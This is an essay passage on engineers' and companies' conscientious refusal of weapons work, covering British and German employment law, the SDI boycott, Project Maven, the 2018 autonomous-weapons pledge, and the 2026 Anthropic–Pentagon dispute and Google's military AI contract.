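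British law is somewhat broader. The Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical as well as religious beliefs if they are genuine, serious, coherent, about a weighty matter and worthy of respect in a democratic society. They must also be more than opinions based on current information. Pacifism should qualify, and a settled conviction that nobody should build autonomous weapons might, but the view that a particular contract is a mistake probably would not.

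Having a protected belief does not entitle an employee to refuse work. An employer can insist on a rule that disadvantages believers if the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. In 2009, the Court of Appeal ruled against a registrar who refused on religious grounds to conduct civil partnerships. In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), however, it held that a school could not dismiss an employee over Facebook posts expressing her beliefs unless dismissal was a proportionate response. An engineer who tells colleagues that missiles are wrong is therefore in a stronger position than one who refuses to design them.

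### Conscience at work in Germany

German law goes furthest in protecting people who refuse, because the constitution guarantees freedom of conscience as well as religion. In May 1989, the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) considered the case of researchers whom a pharmaceutical company had dismissed for refusing to help develop an anti-nausea drug. They feared that armies would use it in a nuclear war to treat soldiers with radiation sickness. The drug was an unusually clear example of dual-use technology, since its purpose was to relieve suffering. A judge who had to agree with the researchers' reasoning might easily have found it far-fetched.

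The court held that an employer should not assign work that puts an employee in an avoidable conflict of conscience. Judges must balance the two sides' interests, considering how serious the conflict is, how likely it is to recur, and how far the employee accepted limits on her freedom by signing the contract. *Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* (2011), a Bundesarbeitsgericht ruling about a Muslim shop worker who would not handle alcohol, confirmed that an employer may be abusing its discretion if it insists on the work despite a serious conflict of faith. In that case, refusing is not misconduct, but the employer can still dismiss the person with notice if it has no other suitable work.

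The latest test of these rules is Arbeitsgericht München's *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (2026), in which Munich's labour court ruled on the case of a tram driver who had been a recognised conscientious objector since 1993. Since August 2024, one of the city's trams has carried camouflage colours and a recruitment slogan for the German army. The driver asked over the radio not to drive it, the control room swapped it for another tram at the terminus, and the company reprimanded him.

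The judges believed him. They defined a decision of conscience as a serious moral decision, in terms of good and evil, that a person experiences as binding, and said that courts may not assess its merits. But they ruled that he had to drive the tram. They reasoned that armed service is at the core of a pacifist's conscience, and that objections to other activities carry less weight the further those activities are from it. He had also come across the tram only once in a year and three-quarters. The company could easily have rearranged one driver's shifts, but it would then have to treat all of its roughly 5,000 employees the same way, and they might object to other advertisements or refuse to repair certain vehicles. His appeal is pending.

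The crop-survey engineer would have a better case than the driver. Tuning software to find targets is much closer to killing than driving a tram with an advertisement on it, and she would be doing it every day. She was also hired to survey crops. A missile engineer who knew what the job was when she took it would have a weaker case, because she agreed to that work. If her company makes only missiles, it also has no other work to offer her.

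German engineers still take a risk by refusing, because they have to predict how a court will balance the competing interests. In *2 AZR 569/14* (2015), the Bundesarbeitsgericht held that persistently refusing work can justify dismissal without notice even if the employee mistakenly believed they had a right to refuse. Engineers are safer if they raise the conflict early and ask for other work, as the tram driver did four months before he encountered the tram.

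### Whether there should be a general right to refuse

Many states excuse conscientious objectors from fighting, so it seems odd to let an employer sack an engineer for refusing to design a missile. The Munich judges' principle that distance reduces the weight of an objection partly explains the difference, but a missile's designer is not very distant from what it does. A right to refuse would also help the people with the most sympathetic reasons for staying, such as the junior engineer on a work visa, who could decline the targeting task and keep both her job and her visa. Colleagues who had the same protection and did the work anyway could no longer say that they would have been fired for refusing.

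Employers have reasonable worries too. They cannot plan if staff may drop out of projects at will. Other employees then have to take over the work, including some who dislike it just as much but did not object. Judges can't easily tell conviction from boredom, especially if they may not ask whether the conviction makes sense. The New Jersey judges added that an employee who follows her conscience should recognise that her colleagues and employer may hear "a different call".

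The state has its strongest case for compelling people to do weapons work in an emergency. Letting engineers quit work on air-defence software during an invasion could leave a city undefended. Germany's constitution allows the government, once the country is under attack, to assign people liable for military service to civilian jobs that supply the armed forces. If a country may conscript soldiers, it is hard to say why it may never conscript programmers, though it should presumably exempt genuine objectors from both kinds of service.

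A limited right to refuse weapons work seems defensible in peacetime. An engineer whose employer moves her to weapons work, as Thomas's employer moved him, should be able to refuse and do other work if the firm has any. Most large firms could do this easily. Someone who joined a missile company to build missiles has a weaker claim to stay on there, but she should at least get unemployment benefits if she leaves on grounds of conscience. There seems to be no good reason for those benefits to depend on whether her objection is religious.

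Even a limited right to refuse weapons work would protect some people who are wrong to refuse. It would cover both an engineer who won't help an army bomb civilians and one who won't help shoot down the bombers. Judges who may not question where people draw the line would have to treat the two alike.

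## Pledges and collective refusals

An engineer who refuses weapons work alone usually gets little help from her professional society, and the law protects only some objections. She may be in a stronger position if others refuse with her. Scientists and engineers have publicly pledged several times to stay out of certain military work, and some later had to choose between the pledge and something they wanted.

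### What a public promise adds

Suppose the crop-survey engineer and eleven colleagues publish a signed statement that they will not write software for choosing targets. Taking such work would now mean breaking her word, so she has a duty to refuse it even if she had none before. If she already had one, the promise gives her another reason to refuse. People can bind themselves not to do things that are otherwise permissible, as when a man promises his wife not to work on Sundays.

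On Darwall's account, the person who receives a promise can insist that it be kept or release the promiser. With a public pledge, it is often unclear who that person is. The best candidates are the other signers, especially any who turned down work because they trusted the rest to do the same. If an engineer signs a pledge and then takes a job working on targeting, a colleague who gave up a promotion because of the pledge has a complaint against her. A newspaper reader who approved of the pledge can criticise her, but gave up nothing because of it.

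Promising to do something wrong doesn't make it right. If engineers have a duty to help defend their country, as Karp and Zamiska think, a pledge to stay out of all defence work is a promise to neglect that duty, and a signer may have to break it. An engineer who signed in peacetime may also have good reason to withdraw if her country is later invaded, but she owes the other signers an open explanation.

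Once the engineer has signed the statement, it is also no longer only her friends who would know if she acted against her views, because anyone can compare the list of names with the list of people on the project. The risk to her reputation is a mild form of enforcement, and it affects people most if they are well known for their principles. If she has said in public that she will leave, her manager also has more reason to believe her.

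Signers also learn about one another. In the earlier example of the guidance system, the project would stop if five of the twelve qualified engineers refused. An engineer who expects to refuse alone has little hope of stopping it, but if she knows that four others will refuse, her own refusal will stop it. A published list can give her that knowledge only if the people on it mean what they signed, and signing is so easy that some may not.

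### The boycott of missile-defence research

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles. The programme to develop it, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", began as research and offered money to universities. In 1985, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois wrote a pledge not to seek or accept SDI funds. They argued that no shield could reliably protect the population against a Soviet attack, and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race. By the middle of 1986, about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half of the professors in the country's twenty leading physics departments.

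The pledge covered one funder and one act, so it was easy to tell whether somebody had kept it. Signing was a bigger sacrifice for some than for others. A laser physicist who signed might have given up a large grant, while a theorist who studied distant galaxies would probably never have applied for one. The boycott did not leave the programme short of researchers. Its research office reported thousands of proposals, far more than it could fund.

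Other scientists thought the boycott was wrong. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, enthusiastically supported missile defence. Supporters argued that shooting down missiles was better than keeping the peace by threatening to kill millions of people. Most of the signers disputed this serious moral argument on technical grounds, telling Congress and the public that the shield would not work. People had more reason to believe the signers because they were turning down money.

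Congress gave SDI considerably less than Reagan asked for. By 1993, when the Clinton administration turned to defences against shorter-range missiles, the government had spent about $30 billion without building the shield. The boycott probably contributed to Congress's doubts, but so did the budget deficit, disappointing tests and the end of the Cold War, and nobody can say how much the boycott mattered.

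### David Parnas leaves the computing panel

David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, objected to the programme from inside it. In 1985, the SDI office appointed him, at $1,000 a day, to a panel on the computing the shield would need. He had spent years helping the US Navy with software for its aircraft and was not against military work. He resigned that June and sent the office eight short essays explaining why nobody could build trustworthy software for the shield.

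Parnas argued, roughly, that engineers come to trust large programs by using them and correcting the faults they find. The shield's software would have to work the first time, in a nuclear war, against missiles and decoys whose behaviour the programmers could only guess at. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and the battle would be over before anyone could fix a fault. A small error in software can also have enormous effects, so passing many tests doesn't show that a program will cope with a slightly different attack.

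Parnas believed that professional responsibility requires engineers to answer for their own actions and to ask whether they are solving the real problem. He had made no public pledge that this job would break. Some colleagues privately agreed with him that the shield could not work, but told him that the money would be spent anyway and would pay for good research. He thought that taking money for a goal they believed impossible breached their responsibility to the public.

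The rest of the panel finished its report without Parnas at the end of the year, and in that sense he was replaceable. It concluded that the computing was feasible if engineers designed a looser, less centralised system, though it criticised the designs that contractors had proposed. But Parnas published his essays, debated defenders of the programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that October, and made the reliability of software a central part of the public argument. Although his resignation did not stop the work, it mattered because he knew the subject and had served on the panel.

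### Project Maven and Google's principles

The 2018 protest at Google began without a pledge. Google was working with the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for use in choosing targets. When employees found out, thousands signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review. About a dozen employees resigned.

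That June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, and published a set of AI principles. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. In October, it dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles.

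The promise was narrower than what the employees had asked for. It covered weapons but not general services that an army might buy, much like Forge's view that a designer is responsible for an artefact's primary purpose. Google said it would go on working with the military in other ways. It later sold cloud and AI services to Israel under the Project Nimbus contract. Google had also said in 2018 that it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned more, which left it free to change the principles without asking anyone.

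In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the lists of weapons and surveillance uses that it would not pursue. In their joint announcement, Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika cited a global competition for leadership in AI and said they believed democracies should lead. When an interviewer asked that year whether he had compromised, Hassabis said he did not think so. He said the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win, and that Google needed to work with governments.

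Hassabis also said that nothing had changed about the principles, because they had always been based on the test that benefits must "substantially outweigh" the risk of harm. That test may well have stayed the same, but people who relied on the 2018 version could not have known that the ban on weapons depended on it. A promise not to make weapons is more definite than a promise to make them only if the benefits are large enough. Many people accept Hassabis's reason for changing course, but it is a reason to withdraw the promise and doesn't show that Google kept it.

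### The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, released the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge in July 2018, a month after Google published its principles. Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The signers rejected such weapons because they believed that people should never leave the decision to kill to a machine, and that the weapons would be dangerously destabilising.

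The signatories called on governments to pass laws against these weapons and promised that, until such laws existed, they would "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them. More than 5,000 people eventually signed, including Hassabis, his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist. DeepMind also signed as an organisation.

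Unlike the missile-defence boycott, the pledge didn't specify what would count as breaking it. Someone who writes the targeting code for a weapon that chooses its own victims is plainly participating, but it is much less clear whether someone "supports" such weapons by improving a general AI system that her employer sells to an army, which might use it in one. The signers also didn't say what they would do if their employers went ahead, and for more than seven years few of them had to decide.

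### Any lawful use

On 9 January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. According to Alexander Turner, then at Google DeepMind, the Pentagon gave its suppliers 180 days to accept them.

The order hit Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, first. Anthropic did not exist in 2018, and its commitment took the form of a usage policy that its customers had to accept. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, so the company was not refusing military work,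 but it forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up all but two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible a kind of surveillance that existing law did not address. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is weaker than the one in the 2018 pledge, whose signers said that machines should never decide to kill. It depended on what Claude could do at the time, so it might no longer apply if the technology improved.

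Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude, called the company's concerns "understandable", and said the Pentagon had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or might use a law on defence production to force it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

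On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label American officials normally reserve for firms linked to foreign adversaries, and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business.

### The case in the courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process first. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI system whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin also pointed out that officials had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat. She accepted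 that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

By contrast, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought Hegseth had acted reasonably. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao doubted that judges could second-guess Hegseth, while the third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, criticised his decision.

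On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials from both parties supported the request, arguing that the ruling would let any administration punish a contractor that fell out of favour (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would take the case.

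Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic was right to refuse. The best argument that it was wrong comes from AFPI, a policy institute that supports Trump's agenda and filed a brief for the government. Its lawyer Joel Thayer says that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, officials who answer to voters should set the terms of war.

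This argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to find another supplier. It is a weaker defence of the penalties, since Thayer accepts that a company may walk away and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. The argument also does not show that a company has to sell a product for a use it believes is unsafe. It does show that a company with military customers should make its limits clear before soldiers come to depend on the product. Anthropic's two limits had been in its policy for the Pentagon from the beginning.

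### Google signs

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It said it had protected the same two limits, though some analysts thought the wording left wide loopholes. The deal led to protests by employees and a boycott by some customers, and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

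Google was still negotiating. Turner had been trying since January to change its policy, first on sales to immigration agencies and then on military AI. His published account gives one participant's view. He only outlines private conversations, and admits that readers can't verify what he says about them. But the account explains in unusual detail how someone inside a company tried to make others keep a pledge.

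Turner reasoned that Dean, as a signer, would have to leave if Google agreed to "any lawful use" terms, and that losing him would seriously harm the company. Within about a day, Turner and some friends collected around 250 signatures from colleagues on a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop such a deal. Dean also signed a legal brief that employees of Google and OpenAI filed in support of Anthropic. Turner and Dean had lunch on 17 March. Turner doesn't report what Dean said, except that Dean did not take up a suggestion that he lead Turner's proposed review body.

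Turner also looked for help outside the company. In February he attended a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell helped found. Russell had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. By Turner's account, Russell told the audience that the association would try, if there was time, to poll its members on supporting Anthropic's right to refuse. He added that whether Google and OpenAI took the same stand seemed to be up to them. The poll never took place. Turner says the association's director gave him several changing reasons, including that Anthropic had already said it would not give way.

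In late April, as news of a deal spread, over 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified AI work. On 27 or 28 April, reporters revealed that Google had signed. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes an agreement that let the Pentagon use Google's Gemini AI system on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Legal experts said that the agreement's wording against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight did not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, said that Google would also have to remove technical safeguards if they interfered with lawful uses. He thought the terms were weaker than OpenAI's, though only part of OpenAI's contract is public.

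Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would keep doing so. Managers had also described providing access to its commercial models on standard industry terms as a responsible way of supporting national security. Turner objects that this description is misleading if the models run on military computers that Google cannot see, which he assumes they do. After what happened to Anthropic, a company that refused had reason to expect a penalty as well as the loss of a contract, and Google's reasons have to be judged with that in mind.

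### Three people who left

Turner resigned after the contract became public, writing that he could no longer work there in good conscience. He had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and left without another job. He knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security. Mayrhofer said that management had "lost its moral compass" and planned to serve out his notice until August.

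Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, took longer. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she joined in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through the electricity grid. Learning about Project Nimbus made her question her role. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon contract became public, using sick leave and holidays, and resigned in October. In a letter urging colleagues to "stay human", she wrote that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would do more harm than good.

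Their objections only partly overlap. Turner accepted some military work, such as missile defence, and wanted binding limits on the rest. Liguori objected to helping any army kill people and had come to doubt the whole project of general-purpose AI. Some military contract might have kept Turner at Google, but probably none would have satisfied Liguori.

Turner criticised Dean for staying on after the contract. In August, Dean left to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research, with three other former Google researchers. *A sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a founding investor. The report does not connect his departure with the Pentagon contract, and leaving to start a company with money from a former employer is not usually considered resigning in protest. The same week, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind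 and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.

Turner concludes that Dean probably never threatened to leave over the contract, because if he had, Google would have won at least some binding terms. That inference is weak, because the Pentagon was refusing to accept limits from anybody, and Dean may have pressed hard and lost. Turner answers that Google could in that case have walked away from the contract, but Google might have decided it could bear losing Dean more easily than the government's anger.

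### Why Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026

The two protests differed in many ways, so it is impossible to say which difference decided the outcome. In 2018, roughly 4,000 of Google's approximately 85,000 employees signed the letter, or nearly 5%. In 2026, about 1,000 of approximately 190,000 eventually signed, or roughly 0.5%. Some of those who didn't sign had not heard of the deal. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company never clearly announced it.

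Employees had also lost bargaining power. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened them and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. She added that after Maven, Google closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. If she is right, the employees' success in 2018 contributed to their failure in 2026, because Google learned from it.

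The risk to Google of refusing had changed even more. Maven was a small contract, reportedly worth about $9 million at first, and in 2018 nobody threatened to cut Google off from other business. In 2026, the government had just tried to cut Anthropic off from military contractors. Several competitors had accepted the terms, so Google could say it was only doing what others did. Employees could also no longer appeal to Google's promise not to make weapons, because the company had withdrawn it a year earlier.

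Even the successful 2018 protest at Google did not stop Project Maven, because the Pentagon continued the drone software project with other contractors, including Palantir. The protest changed only Google's part in the work, and the company was wary of defence projects for several years. People who think engineers should not take part in wrongful killing would count this as a success, but those who care only about the people the drones might harm have less reason to, unless the delay and the loss of Google's skill spared some of them.

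OpenAI's apology suggests that protest could still have some effect in 2026. The company's customers could switch to a competitor in minutes and say so publicly, which put pressure on the company that employees alone could not. Google's contract attracted much less attention, perhaps because it came two months later, when people had got used to such agreements.

### Scarce specialists and long lists of names

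Ordinary engineers are easier to replace, which supports Turner's view that one indispensable researcher counts for more than a hundred of them, especially if other top researchers want to work with that person.

The Pentagon's talks with Google offer some evidence for this. In March, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on the company because they feared it might pull out later, as it had in 2018. The legal brief that Dean and other researchers had signed added to their concern. A few prominent names seem to have caused more hesitation than the hundreds on the April letter, but partly because officials remembered a protest by thousands. Long lists of names also give a specialist like Dean some assurance that he speaks for others.

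The events of August also show how far a company will go to avoid losing such people completely. Google lost Dean and several other leading researchers that year, when its next flagship model was already months late. It survived, and its parent company invested in Dean's new business. If he had threatened in April to leave over the contract, Google would have had to weigh it against a loss it could evidently bear but would have liked to avoid, and nobody knows how it would have chosen.

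A refusal that relies on several specialists is much more likely to succeed if it doesn't need all of them to hold firm. Suppose ten specialists agree to resign unless the company drops a contract, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding firm. If the company will give way only when all ten hold firm, the chance of success is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If seven are enough, it is about 99%.

That calculation assumes that people decide independently, but they don't. Turner describes how a company could break such a group by offering retention bonuses of, say, $15 million to its more senior members. Once two have accepted, the other eight have reason to fear that resigning would achieve nothing, so more of them stay. He therefore wanted to rely on one person, with a few senior colleagues ready to back him up. But relying on one person fails completely if that person decides not to resign.

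Companies face a harder version of this problem, because a government may need only one of them to say yes. If three companies each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, all three would refuse about half the time. With eight companies, the chance falls to 17%. The Pentagon reached new agreements with eight companies, and a senior official, Emil Michael, called the agreements a "counterstatement" to the dispute with Anthropic. Turner admits that Elon Musk's company xAI would have supplied its AI regardless of what Google did. A joint refusal might also have broken competition law.

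Refusal still makes sense for someone who objects to doing the work herself. But these cases suggest that engineers who want to stop a project have the best chance when the needed skill is rare and a partial walkout is enough, as with the twelve engineers and the guidance system. When many firms can supply much the same thing, a law or treaty is more likely to work than a pledge, which is why the 2018 signers also called for legal restrictions.

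### Whether an unkept pledge weakens later ones

Turner argues that people who promise never to support autonomous weapons and then stay at a company that sells AI to the military without binding limits teach governments and employers to ignore such promises. He thinks their later pledges will be worth less and eventually nothing. He says that signers who stayed should explain how staying fits the pledge, say openly that they no longer hold to it, or leave.

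Whether those signers broke the pledge depends on what "support" means. On a narrow reading, they broke it only if they helped build a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, and Gemini was not one. The Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said that current models were too slow and too large to run on something like a drone. On a broader reading, they broke it if they kept improving a system that may help choose targets for a military that wants autonomous weapons. Turner holds the broader view, and the argument about chosen ignorance supports him up to a point, because a supplier that gives up the right to object cannot later plead that it didn't know. But an employee who neither signed the contract nor had a vote on it bears less blame than the company.

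Turner's demand that signers explain themselves seems fair on either reading. An explanation takes far less than resigning, and the other signers are entitled to know whether they can still count on a person's promise. A signer who, like Hassabis, now believes the world has become much more dangerous could give that as his reason for no longer keeping the pledge, so that even people who disagreed would understand his decision. Dropping a promise openly does less damage to other people's promises than staying on the list and saying nothing.

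There is little evidence that broken pledges weaken later ones, because the effect would take years to appear and other things would change in the meantime. There is better evidence that acting on an objection makes later objections more credible. In March 2026, Pentagon officials were still worried about what Google's employees had done eight years earlier. But governments can adapt. After the dispute with Anthropic, Michael said that the Pentagon would "never again" depend on a single AI provider, so the next company that refuses will probably have less effect.

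The 2018 pledge could have avoided much of its trouble by being as specific as the physicists' boycott, which named one source of money that signers would refuse. An engineer could promise, for example, to resign within three months if her employer sold targeting software without a binding requirement that a person approve each attack. Far fewer people would sign such a pledge, and some who did would regret it. But her colleagues and employer would know what would make her resign, and they would not have to argue about the meaning of "support".
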